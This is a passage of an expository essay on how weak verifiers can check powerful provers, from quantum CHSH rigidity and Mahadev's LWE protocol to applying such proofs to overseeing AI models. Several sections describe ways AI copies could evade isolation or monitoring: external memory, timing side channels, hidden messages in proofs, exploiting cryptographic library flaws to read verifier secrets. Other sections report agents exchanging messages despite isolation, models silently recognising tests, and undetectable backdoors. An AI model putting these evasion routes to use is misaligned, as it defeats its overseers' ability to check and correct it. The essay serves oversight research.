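probability of winning = 1/2 + √2/4 − (√2/8) × (average value of M₀² + M₁²),

where M₀ = (A₀ + A₁)/2 − B₀/√2 and M₁ = (A₀ − A₁)/2 − B₁/√2.

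The first two terms total about 85.4%. The average of a square cannot be negative, so the last term can only lower the score. To reach the maximum, M₀ and M₁ must both give zero when applied to the devices' shared state. Bob's results must then match particular combinations of Alice's measurements, which is possible only if each device's two filter settings are 45° apart and the shared state contains an entangled pair. If the score is slightly below the maximum, M₀ and M₁ must still give nearly zero when applied to the shared state, so the strategy must be close to the ideal one.

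A verifier has to play many games to estimate the devices' score, and the devices may remember earlier games. They could use that memory to decide which qubits to measure later, or measure overlapping sets of qubits in different games. Reichardt and colleagues gave a simple example of why choosing qubits based on memory fails. Suppose two devices, Alice and Bob, have two entangled pairs left before the last game, and each chooses between them by looking at its own record of earlier games. They must choose the same pair to score well, but their records match only partly and they cannot compare records. To agree nearly every time, they must choose the same pair almost regardless of their records. Reichardt and colleagues proved more generally that, in most randomly chosen blocks of consecutive games, devices with a near-maximal score start with close to one entangled pair per game and measure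 the pairs one after another.

### From a game to a checked computation

Reichardt and colleagues used this result to let a fully classical verifier check any quantum computation. They needed two devices because a classical computer with unlimited computing power can simulate a single quantum device, and no classical questioner could tell the simulation from a real device.

The computation relies on teleportation, which uses entanglement and ordinary messages to transfer a quantum state. Bob measures his halves of several entangled pairs to put Alice's halves in a resource state, which has one gate of the program built in. Alice then makes joint measurements on two qubits, called Bell measurements, to carry the output of one gate to the input of the next. The verifier directs both devices and tracks the corrections that their results require.

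Either device could ignore its instructions, so the verifier switches at random between four tasks.

| Task | Alice's instructions | Bob's instructions | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHSH games | Play the game | Play the game | Whether the devices share entangled pairs and measure them correctly |
| Check on Bob | Play the game | Prepare resource states | Whether Bob prepares the right states |
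| Check on Alice | Make Bell measurements | Play the game | Whether Alice makes the right measurements |
| Computation | Make Bell measurements | Prepare resource states | The answer |

Alice cannot tell the computation from the check on Alice, because her instructions look the same in both and she has no access to Bob's. The same is true for Bob. In each check, the other device receives instructions that look like another CHSH game, which the earlier games have already forced it to play almost honestly, so the verifier can rely on its results to measure the device being checked. A device that cheats in the computation must also cheat in its own check, and the verifier runs the computation only a small fraction of the time.

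The verifier could accidentally carry messages between the devices, because during the computation it has to choose some instructions based on earlier answers. Bob's answers could therefore influence the instructions Alice receives. Attackers can exploit this in some related protocols, but Reichardt and colleagues proved that in this protocol the devices learn nothing from the verifier's choices. The protocol is also blind, meaning each device learns at most the length of the computation.

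### The cost of two provers

Reichardt, Unger and Vazirani (2012), in the full version of *A classical leash for a quantum system*, called the scheme impractical but theoretically efficient, because the resources it needs grow polynomially with the size of the program. Coladangelo, Grilo and colleagues (2024), in *Verifier-on-a-Leash*, cite an estimate that these resources grow at least as fast as g⁸¹⁹² for a program with g gates. For two gates, g⁸¹⁹² is about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A major cause of this growth is that the honest devices' score is only very slightly different from the score the verifier must rule out, so the verifier has to play far more games than the number of entangled pairs the computation uses.

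Other researchers reduced the number of operations in stages. For a program with g gates, a 2015 protocol with two provers needed about g²⁰⁴⁸ operations. Another protocol from the same year needed about g⁴ log g, but it also needed more provers for larger programs. Coladangelo and colleagues designed a protocol that needs only two provers and on the order of g log g operations. For 1,000 gates, ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,000 operations, compared with about 10¹³ for the second 2015 protocol.

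They started from Broadbent's protocol, in which the verifier has a small quantum device and questions a single prover. In their version, a second prover replaces that device, and the classical verifier checks its behavior with rigidity tests. Some of the test questions are identical to those in the real computation, so the second prover cannot tell when it is being tested. Most earlier rigidity tests became less accurate as the number of entangled pairs grew. The new test is equally accurate for any number of pairs, which accounts for much of the saving.

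The leash protocol hides the program from the provers, but it needs more rounds of questions when the program has more layers of a certain kind of gate. The program also stays hidden only if the provers remain apart after the protocol ends, since they could otherwise combine what they know. A second version, the Dog-Walker protocol, needs only a fixed number of rounds but reveals the program. Coladangelo and colleagues still described a physical implementation as a challenge for available technology.

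These protocols cannot control an ordinary AI model the way they control quantum provers. The model runs on classical hardware, so two copies of it cannot win more than 75% of CHSH games, and Reichardt and colleagues note that their rigidity theorems have no classical analogue. An overseer can still question the copies separately, which works for classical provers too, as in the Magic Square game.

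### How much two provers can prove

Complexity theorists have worked out how much separation adds when the provers are classical. MIP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning two or more separated provers of unlimited power. It equals NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. With one prover, the verifier can check only problems in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is a smaller class.

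MIP = NEXP means that separated provers can convince a verifier that a valid proof exists even if the proof is far too long to read. If the proof has 2¹⁰⁰ characters, the verifier needs only 100 bits to name a position in it. The verifier asks the provers about a few random positions and compares their answers, as the Magic Square verifier compares two answers about one cell. Honest provers write the proof in a special form in which any error would affect many positions, so a few questions are enough to find an error.

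Entangled provers can pass every round of the Magic Square game even though it has no solution, so a test that is sound for classical provers may be unsound for entangled ones. Aaronson recalls in *MIP∗=RE* that researchers originally expected entanglement to weaken these proofs, if it changed anything. In 2012, Tsuyoshi Ito and Thomas Vidick showed that a verifier could still check everything in NEXP with entangled provers. Researchers later found that entanglement makes the proofs stronger, because the verifier can ask questions that only entangled provers can answer.

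Ji and colleagues took this to its limit with the theorem MIP∗ = RE. MIP∗ is the version of MIP in which the provers may share entanglement. RE is the class of problems for which a computer can eventually confirm every "yes" answer but may run forever when the answer is "no". A typical example is whether a given program ever stops. *Favorite Theorems* (2024), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, explains that a single prover could state how many steps the program takes, and the verifier could run it for that long. Two entangled provers can convince the verifier that the program stops, and the time this takes the verifier depends only on the program's length, not on how long the program runs. But they cannot convince it that a program will never stop.

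Neither theorem gives a practical protocol, because the honest provers would need far too much computing power. For the hardest problems in NEXP, they would have to find exponentially long proofs. For MIP∗ = RE, Aaronson explains that interesting cases would require two astronomically powerful quantum computers sharing an astronomical amount of entanglement. Neither proof system therefore meets the requirement of being doubly efficient. The theorems do show how much a verifier gains just from keeping the provers apart. MIP = NEXP also led to the PCP theorem, the main tool for proving that even approximate answers to some problems are hard to find.

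### Agreeing beforehand and communicating later

Two copies of an AI model have the same training and tend to give the same answers, but this does not rule them out as separated provers. As Ji and colleagues explain, the provers in these proofs may agree on a joint strategy before the questioning begins. Soundness must hold against even the best pair of strategies they could choose, so it also covers identical copies. The proof fails only if the provers can communicate after the verifier has started asking questions.

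*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) recalls a well-known story that illustrates the difference. Some students miss an exam and blame a flat tyre. The professor puts them in separate rooms and asks each one which tyre it was. They will probably disagree if they have not prepared for the question, but they will all pass if they agreed beforehand to say the front left.

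The professor's method fails against prepared students because they can learn a false story that has no contradictions. Provers can't do this against the Magic Square verifier. No grid satisfies all six rules, so any answers they prepare will fail for at least one pair of questions. The designer of a multi-prover proof has to ensure that prepared answers fail in this way for every false claim. That requires stating the claim exactly, which is easy for a quantum program and much harder for a question such as whether a business plan is safe. Asking separate copies of an AI about the business plan would reveal careless lies but not well-prepared ones. This application to AI is an inference from how the proofs work.

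Debate does not require isolating the AI systems, which answer each other's arguments openly, as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes. It does require them to have opposed incentives, because if both prefer the same false answer, neither will expose the other's errors. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) states a stronger requirement, that one of the two systems is truthful.

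Two copies with identical goals could therefore work as provers in a multi-prover proof but might be useless in a debate. If two rivals had a private channel, they could use it to cheat in a multi-prover proof, but they could still expose each other's lies in a debate. Cross-examination, in which a judge can question an earlier copy of a debater, combines features of both methods.

### What isolation means for software

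A language model is easier to isolate than a person in some respects. Its weights, the numbers it learns in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. Its answer depends on these weights, the text it can read at that moment (its context) and any random numbers it draws. If the operator gives each question to a fresh copy with an empty context, the copy has no record of the other questions.

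Such a model behaves like a fixed table with one answer for every possible question. Looking up one entry does not change the others. The computer works out each entry only when someone asks for it, but the order of the questions does not affect the answers. Ji and colleagues describe a classical prover in a single-round proof the same way, as a function from questions to answers.

One model can therefore play both provers in the Magic Square game. If an operator asks it for a row and then for a cell in the same conversation, it can copy the value from its first answer and always pass. If the operator resets it between the two questions, its answers have to come from a fixed table, and it fails on at least one of the 18 pairs.

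Guan and colleagues formalized this idea as a rewindable interactive proof. The verifier saves the AI's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The AI's next answer cannot depend on anything the verifier did between the save and the reset. The verifier can therefore question the AI as though looking up single characters in a document the AI had already written. The saved state must include the source of the AI's random numbers, so that the same question always gets the same answer.

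Resetting can catch more cheating than a second prover does. In the usual method with two provers, the first answers all of the verifier's questions and the second answers one of them, chosen at random. A mismatch shows that the first prover changed its answers to suit the questions, but this method divides the chance of rejecting a false claim by the number of questions. If a verifier asks 20 questions and would otherwise reject a false claim with probability 2/3, the probability falls to 1/30. With resetting, it stays at 2/3, because every answer comes from the same fixed state. Encryption can also let one machine imitate two provers, if the machine cannot break the encryption.

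Resetting works only if it covers everything the AI can read or change. Guan and colleagues emphasise that soundness fails if a cheating AI can use external storage that the verifier does not restore. Many AI agents have such storage, for example files, databases, web pages or a memory feature that carries notes between conversations. An agent could write its first question there and read it after the reset.

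Copies that run at the same time raise the same problem, and may also have side channels, which are unintended ways to pass information. On a shared machine, one copy might slow down another by doing extra work, and the pattern of delays could carry a message. One copy can also send information to another through the overseer, if the overseer pastes the first copy's answer into the second's prompt or lets that answer influence the next question. Reichardt and colleagues had to prove that their verifier did not leak information in this way, and an overseer of AI copies would need a similar argument.

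Physicists can sometimes rule out communication between two devices by placing them so far apart that light cannot travel between them before both have answered. This would not work for copies of a language model that take a second to reply, because light can cross the diameter of the Earth in about 0.04 seconds. Operators must instead rely on software barriers, restricted networks and control of what each copy can reach. In August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages.

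### Proposals that rely on isolated superintelligences

Negozio's multi-box protocol would use isolation on a much larger scale. It would place several superintelligences, AI systems that surpass every human at all mental tasks, in separate boxes with no direct contact with people or each other. Each could submit a proof that it is aligned, and the others would judge its validity. Systems would gain reputation for correct judgements and lose it for incorrect ones. A system with a high reputation could leave its box once several other highly reputed systems had accepted its proof.

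The protocol has no human judge, so it takes as true the majority view of a "consistent group", the largest group of systems whose judgements usually agree. Negozio argues that isolated and very different systems could agree consistently only by recognising what is true, since they would have no way to coordinate on the same lies.

He supports this with a theorem, which assumes that a pair with at least one dishonest system agrees on each item with probability exactly 1/2, independently of the other items. Suppose each honest system makes independent errors 10% of the time. Two honest systems then agree on 82% of items, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. With ten systems and 500 items, the chance that at least one pair's agreement rate differs from its expected value by 10 percentage points or more is below 0.5%. A threshold of 65% would then separate the honest systems from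 the rest.

The assumption about dishonest systems removes most of the difficulty. Two systems that approve every proof would agree on every item without exchanging messages. A system that judges honestly except on the one proof that matters would agree with the honest systems almost all the time. The theorem excludes both behaviours by assumption, whereas a sound multi-prover proof has to cover them. The theorem also assumes that at least two of the systems are honest.

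The protocol also doesn't fully isolate the systems, because they can read each other's proofs and could hide messages in them. Negozio would reward systems for reporting hidden messages and terminate the senders. He dismisses unreported messages because "undetected means unreceived". But with a secret code, the intended recipient can read a message that nobody else notices.

Negozio says that the protocol does not specify how to build superintelligences that differ enough from each other, or how to contain them physically. Copies of one model would not be suitable, because the argument depends on diversity. Physical containment is a problem for every box, and he acknowledges that keeping many superintelligences increases the risk that at least one will escape.

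## What does cryptography give a weak verifier, and would it hold against an AI?

A classical verifier can gain an advantage over a single quantum prover by generating a secret key, even without a trusted quantum device or a second prover to compare answers with. In public-key cryptography, anyone can use a published key to scramble information, but only the holder of the matching secret key can unscramble it quickly. An ordinary laptop can generate both keys in a fraction of a second. A verifier can therefore send a much stronger machine a task whose results only the verifier can read.

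Cryptography gives computational soundness, which holds only against provers that cannot solve a problem assumed to be hard. The problem has to be hard for quantum computers too, which rules out factoring. This guarantee is weaker than that of the trap protocols, which hold against a prover of unlimited power.

### Equations with small errors

The usual choice is learning with errors, or LWE. The task is to find secret numbers from equations that are all slightly wrong. For a toy example, let the secret be the pair (3, 8), and do all arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The owner of the secret publishes three equations, each with an error of at most 1:

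- 5s₁ + 2s₂ ≈ 15
- 4s₁ + 9s₂ ≈ 15
- 7s₁ + 3s₂ ≈ 11

The exact values would be 14, 16 and 11. Someone who treats the first two equations as exact and solves them in the usual way gets the wrong answer, (1, 5), which gives 5 instead of 11 in the third equation. The usual method multiplies and adds equations, so the small errors grow until they hide the secret.

An attacker could still try all 289 possible pairs here, but real systems have hundreds of unknowns. *TAPAS* (2025), a collection of datasets for machine-learning attacks on LWE, notes that under certain conditions no known classical or quantum algorithm solves LWE in polynomial time.

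The same equations can produce a trapdoor claw-free pair, the main tool in Mahadev's protocol. This is a pair of functions, f₀ and f₁, that share the same outputs. Each output comes from one input to each function, and these two inputs are called a claw. Anyone can compute the functions, but finding a claw is hard without the trapdoor, a secret that lets its owner recover both inputs from an output.

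In the toy example, f₀ puts its input into the left-hand sides of the three equations. f₁ does the same and adds the published right-hand sides, 15, 15 and 11. Adding them has almost the same effect as adding the secret s to the input, so f₁(x) is close to f₀(x + s). For instance, f₀(6, 10) is (16, 12, 4) and f₁(3, 2) is (0, 11, 4). Each entry differs by at most 1, since 16 and 0 are 1 apart modulo 17. The real functions add fresh noise, much larger than these differences, so that nobody can tell which function produced an output.

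Anyone who found both inputs could subtract (3, 2) from (6, 10) and get the secret (3, 8), so finding a claw is at least as hard as solving the equations. The verifier gets its trapdoor by choosing the coefficients so that it can remove the noise.

### Mahadev's protocol

In Mahadev's *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (2018), the verifier first translates its computational problem into an energy formula for n qubits, a sum of terms that each involve only a few qubits. If the answer to the problem is "yes", some state of the qubits has low energy, and a quantum computer can prepare it. If the answer is "no", every state has a higher energy.

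Two kinds of measurement are enough to estimate the energy. A standard measurement reads a qubit as 0 or 1. A Hadamard measurement is sensitive to the relative sign of the amplitudes for 0 and 1. A verifier with a trusted measuring device could simply ask the prover for the state and measure it. Mahadev's protocol makes the prover do the measuring, in four steps:

1. The verifier secretly chooses a measurement for each qubit and sends the prover a pair of functions for it. For a Hadamard measurement, it sends a claw-free pair. For a standard measurement, it sends a pair whose outputs never overlap, so each output has only one possible input. The prover cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart without solving LWE.
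2. The prover prepares its state and commits to each qubit. It applies f₀ to the part of the state where the qubit is 0 and f₁ to the part where it is 1, using all possible inputs at once. Then it measures the output and reports the result, y. With a claw-free pair, the qubit is now in a combination of "0 with input x₀" and "1 with input x₁", with its original amplitudes.
3. The verifier chooses at random between a test round and a measurement round. In a test round, the prover measures each qubit and its input in the standard way and reports both. The verifier checks that they really produce y.
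4. In a measurement round, the prover makes a Hadamard measurement of everything. For each qubit, it reports a bit b and a string of bits d, which comes from measuring the input. The verifier uses its trapdoors to work out the results it wanted.

For a qubit that needed a standard measurement, the verifier ignores b and d. Only one of the two functions could have produced y, so when the prover measured y, it also measured the qubit without knowing it. The verifier then uses the trapdoor to find out whether the result was 0 or 1.

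For a Hadamard measurement, the verifier recovers x₀ and x₁ and calculates

result = b ⊕ d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁).

The verifier flips b if d has a 1 in an odd number of the positions where x₀ and x₁ differ. Suppose x₀ is 0110 and x₁ is 0011, which differ in the second and fourth positions. If d is 1100, the verifier flips b, and if d is 1010, it leaves b alone. The prover has d but not the positions where x₀ and x₁ differ, so it cannot determine whether the bit it reports will count as a 0 or a 1.

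The commitment also stops the prover from changing its qubit freely, because undoing the commitment would require both x₀ and x₁, and the prover cannot find both. It can still make some changes, such as reversing the sign of the amplitude for 1. But it could have made the same changes before committing, so the verifier's results still match those of some real quantum state.

The verifier needs nothing more, because every real state has too much energy if the true answer is "no". A prover that could invent its results might report an energy that no state can have. As Quantum Frontiers explains, such a prover might claim that both kinds of measurement on one qubit are certain to give 0, which the uncertainty principle forbids.

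Mahadev's guarantee also covers provers that sometimes fail. An efficient computer cannot tell the results of a prover that never fails from measurements of a real quantum state. If a prover fails with probability p, its results are within a distance of about √p of those of a prover that never fails. A prover that fails 1% of the time could therefore shift the results by about 10%, and one that fails 0.01% of the time by about 1%. *Succinct Classical Verification of Quantum Computation* (2022) describes the full protocol as repeating this exchange many times in sequence.

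Mahadev proved that a classical verifier can check every problem in BQP this way, as long as no efficient quantum computer can solve LWE with a superpolynomial noise ratio. A superpolynomial ratio means the modulus (17 in the toy example) is larger than the noise by a factor that grows faster than any power of the problem's size. LWE gets easier as this ratio grows, so the proof relies on a stronger assumption than ordinary encryption needs.

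Quantum Frontiers calls the theorem a "win-win", because a prover that cheats successfully must have broken an important encryption problem, which would be an impressive quantum result. This would be less reassuring to someone overseeing an AI, because the overseer would have accepted a false answer and might never learn that the prover had broken anything.

### Making one prover act as two

Encryption can also replace the physical separation between two provers. In 2023, Yael Kalai, Alex Lombardi, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Lisa Yang published a general method, now called the KLVY compiler, that turns any game for separated provers into a conversation with one prover. For a game with two players, Alice and Bob, the conversation has four messages:

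1. The verifier sends Alice's question in encrypted form.
2. The prover works out Alice's answer without decrypting the question, using homomorphic encryption, and returns the answer in encrypted form.
3. The verifier sends Bob's question unencrypted.
4. The prover gives Bob's answer. The verifier decrypts Alice's answer and checks whether the two answers win the game.

The prover answers for Alice before it receives Bob's question. It then answers for Bob with Alice's question available only in a form it cannot read.

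The Magic Square game shows why this works against a classical prover. Suppose an analyst asks the prover about every cell in turn, each time resetting the prover to its state just after the first reply. As with separated provers, the answers form a grid with at least one wrong row or column. To do better than separated provers, the prover would have to make the wrong line depend on the encrypted question, so that the verifier asked about it less often. But if the grid depended noticeably on that question, the analyst could use the grid to learn about the question, which would break the encryption. The prover therefore does at most negligibly better than two separated provers. *A computational test of quantum contextuality, and even simpler proofs of quantumness* (2024) states this bound for every two-player game.

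The argument fails for a quantum prover, because measuring one answer disturbs the state that would have produced the others. Kalai and her co-authors proved that an honest quantum prover can reach the score of two entangled provers, but not that a dishonest one can do no better. The missing bound came in stages:

- *A bound on the quantum value of all compiled nonlocal games* (2024) proved one for every two-player game, in the limit of very long encryption keys.
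- *Bounding the asymptotic quantum value of all multipartite compiled non-local games* (2025) extended it to any number of players.
- *Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite compiled nonlocal games* (2025) gave explicit bounds for keys of finite length.

The first two bounds use the commuting-operator value, which is the best possible score when the players' measurements do not affect each other, whether or not the players hold separate quantum systems. In the CHSH game it is the same 85.4% that players with separate systems can reach, but MIP∗ = RE implies that in some games it is higher.

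Compiled games gave classical verifiers another way to check quantum computations, built from separate parts that are easier to analyse. *On the Power of Oblivious State Preparation* (2024) showed that other methods of blind computation can replace homomorphic encryption. *A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* (June 2026) used this general version in work on short proofs for QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, in which the witness is a quantum state.

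An overseer who can reset an AI between questions gains little from this method, because resetting has the same effect and takes far less computation than running a large model on encrypted data. Encryption would matter more if someone else controlled the hardware, since that person could secretly skip a reset but could not read the encrypted question. Both conclusions are inferences from how the methods work.

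### Why a hardness assumption could bind an AI

Interactive proofs often assume a prover with unlimited computing power, but every real AI runs on physical hardware. If breaking a key takes 2¹²⁸ operations, a machine that performs a billion billion operations a second would need about 800 times the age of the universe to break it. A cleverer AI on the same machine would need just as long, unless it found a method with fewer steps.

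Timing also favours the verifier. A prover in Mahadev's protocol has to cheat during the conversation, because breaking the key later does not change the verdict, whereas someone who steals an encrypted email can keep it for decades and wait for a better attack. The verifier can also set a time limit and use new keys for every conversation. However, an AI that had already found a fast general algorithm for breaking the keys could use it every time.

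Nobody has proved that no fast algorithm for LWE exists. Such a proof would also solve a famous open problem in mathematics by showing that P is different from NP. Cryptographers trust LWE because many people have tried to solve it efficiently and failed.

Two recent claims tested that trust. Chen's *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (2024) announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for some versions of LWE. According to The Quantum Insider's *Scientists Spot Mistake in Proposed PQC-Cracking Algorithm*, other researchers found a bug in the ninth step, and Chen said he did not know how to fix it.

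In August 2026, Simon claimed in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* to solve a related problem, which is to find a secret number s from quantum states that each combine "0 with x" and "1 with x + s". These states are much like the committed qubits in Mahadev's protocol. Within two weeks, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that the algorithm cannot work. Simon posted a revised version in October, but according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), the refutation had not been withdrawn.

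### What AI systems did to lattice cryptography in 2026

LWE belongs to a family of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. By July 2026, language models could attack the mathematics of encryption, although as recently as March *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) had stated that they could only find mistakes in the code.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, and had survived two years of expert review. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited before. For the smallest version, which the designers had published as a target for attackers, the attack reduced the number of operations needed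 to recover a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and its supervisor was not an expert in lattice cryptography. *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers then withdrew it from the competition. The attack still takes exponential time, and it is specific to HAWK, which relies on a different lattice problem from LWE.

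A second result came closer to LWE. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* attributes them to an internal Claude research model. One paper gives a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, including some versions of LWE. Structured lattices have an extra algebraic pattern that makes encryption faster. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the input's length but much more slowly than 2ⁿ.

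The speed-up appears only for enormous lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the degree, one measure of the structure, is between 256 and 1,024 in the current standards, far too small for the attack to help. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest standard versions. The group expects the attack to improve but does not know whether the improvements will matter in practice.

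Mahadev's assumption concerns ordinary LWE, which is unstructured. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG considered this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic became less confident in structured lattices over the long term and more confident in unstructured ones. The theorem behind Mahadev's protocol therefore still stands, but an engineer who used structured lattices to make the protocol faster would rely on a less well-supported assumption.

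Other long-held assumptions may also be false. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports OpenAI's claim to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that any algorithm needs exponential time to decide whether the variables in a certain kind of logical formula can be set to make the formula true. A group that includes two of the conjecture's proposers is to check the proof. CIRG mentions new classical attacks on structured lattices that already use the result, though they run only slightly faster than exponential time.

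AI has also contributed to research led by people. *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (2026) credits ChatGPT with help on the mathematical bounds over several weeks and Claude with checking the proof.

In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Vaikuntanathan, one of the inventors of the KLVY compiler, said that people should encourage attacks by the best AI models, because only such attacks would make cryptography more trustworthy. Failed attacks are a good reason for confidence when the model reports what it finds. But an overseer has to consider that the AI may be trying to cheat, which would give it a reason to hide a successful attack. A failed search by one AI is also weak evidence of what a stronger one could find.

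An overseer also can't establish whether LWE is secure just by asking an AI. An AI that has broken a key can prove it by revealing the key, but there is nothing similar it can reveal to prove that no attack exists. Even a claimed attack can be hard to check. Mythos also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Finding the attack took a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

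### Cheating without solving the problem

An AI might be able to cheat without solving LWE. Mahadev's theorem assumes that the verifier follows the protocol and keeps its trapdoors secret, but in practice the trapdoors are stored on a computer and used by ordinary software. Anthropic reports that Mythos had earlier found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, where programmers had implemented sound algorithms incorrectly. An AI could exploit such a flaw to read the verifier's secrets, or break into the verifier's computer and change the verdict.

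These flaws are easier to fix than a broken assumption. The verifier's program can be small, its computer can have no other network connection, and programmers can use formal methods to prove that the code matches its design. They cannot prove that LWE is hard. To reduce the risk from a broken assumption, CIRG advises encryption users to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations.

A verifier could do something similar by requiring the prover to pass two protocols that rely on unrelated hard problems. The verifier would then accept a false claim only if the prover could cheat in both. This extension is an inference. It would require a second hard problem that supports the same kind of protocol, and few such problems are known.

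### Proving that a model produced an output

Current AI models run on classical computers, so an overseer doesn't need Mahadev's protocol to check their calculations. Cryptographers have developed proofs of correct inference, where inference means running a trained model on an input. The prover, usually the company that runs the model, first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each output, it supplies a proof that the committed weights, applied to the given prompt and random numbers, produce that output.

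Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Suppose a prover claims that A × B = C, where all three matrices have n rows and n columns. The verifier picks a random column of n numbers, r, and checks whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, computing B × r first.

Ordinary multiplication takes about n³ steps to compute the product, while the check takes about 3n². For n = 4,096, that is about 69 billion steps compared with 50 million. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime q and C is wrong, the check misses the error with probability at most 1/q. Proofs of inference use more elaborate versions of this idea, so the verifier does not need to see the weights or repeat the rest of the calculation.

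Producing the proof is the slow part. zkLLM, published in 2024, could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. A data-centre processor typically completes such a pass in about a second or less without a proof, so proving it made the work at least hundreds of times slower. Newer systems are probably faster, but leading models are also much larger. A company might therefore prove only a random sample of its outputs, chosen by the customer after the company has committed to all of them.

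A valid proof shows that the company did not secretly switch to a cheaper model or edit the answer. If an auditor has tested a model and recorded its commitment, customers can also confirm that they are using that model. But the proof does not show that the tests were good or that the model has no backdoor.

A proof that a model produced an output also does not show that the output is true or useful. If a model falsely states that a business plan is safe, the company running it can still give a valid proof that the model produced that statement. A customer learns more from a proof of a quantum program's output, because the customer wrote the program to answer their question.

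## What can be done to an AI that cannot be done to a quantum computer?

The operator of an AI model can inspect its internal state while it runs. Nobody can do this with a quantum computer, because measuring an unknown quantum state usually disturbs it, and no device can copy the state first. A device that copied 0 and 1 correctly would turn an equal combination of 0 and 1 into a combination of 00 and 11, but two copies of the original combination would also include 01 and 10.

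It isn't practical for a verifier to reconstruct a large quantum state by requesting it many times and measuring it each time. Sevilla and Moreno (2019) point out in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research* that the number of repetitions needed grows at least in proportion to the state's number of amplitudes, and a 50-qubit state has about 10¹⁵ amplitudes. Quantum verifiers therefore have to rely on what the machine reports.

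An AI model's weights and activations are ordinary numbers in a computer's memory. The operator can read and copy them, change some and rerun the model, and reset it between questions. This access is useful only if someone can work out what the numbers mean. In a passage that Sevilla and Moreno quote, Christiano wrote that developers could better predict dangerous failures "if we could actually understand those thoughts".

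### Translating activations into English

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method that turns activations into readable text. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Anthropic trains the pair to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so a description that omits important information scores badly. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a rhyming couplet, for example, the descriptions mentioned the rhyme "rabbit" before the model wrote it.

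Anthropic used the method in safety audits, and the descriptions added to the evidence that its models often recognise tests without saying so. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the descriptions referred to a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in under 1% of real conversations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a case from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model apparently reasoned about a grader, although the prompt did not mention grading and the model's output did not acknowledge this reasoning.

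These findings are useful leads, but nobody knows for certain what the models were computing. *AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 language models, each trained to have a known hidden behaviour. There were 14 such behaviours, including secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. Asking the models directly did not reveal these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent the model prompts and studied its replies. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent.

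Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders after *AuditBench* came out. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents with the method beat agents without it on an auditing benchmark, even when they could not see the misaligned model's training data. Reading a model's internals can therefore help an auditor find a hidden behaviour. Neither experiment shows that an auditor who finds no hidden behaviour can conclude that the model has none.

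The descriptions can also be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and a description with a false claim can still allow it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that changing one claim may greatly affect the copy that reconstructs the activation but affect the model itself much less, or the reverse. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the method identifies internal states without explaining why the model behaved as it did. Dubach recommends checking repeated themes independently and warns that training a model to produce harmless-looking descriptions could teach it to satisfy the reader.

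The method also differs from quantum protocols that use a trusted device far simpler than the prover, because its measuring instrument is a pair of language models as complex as the one under study. This comparison is an inference.

### Backdoors that survive inspection

Interpretability could fail completely if the person who trained a model wanted to hide something. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a program for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate program but keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to work out how to change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the program approves it. This hidden mechanism is called a backdoor, and it is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the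 program from an honestly trained one.

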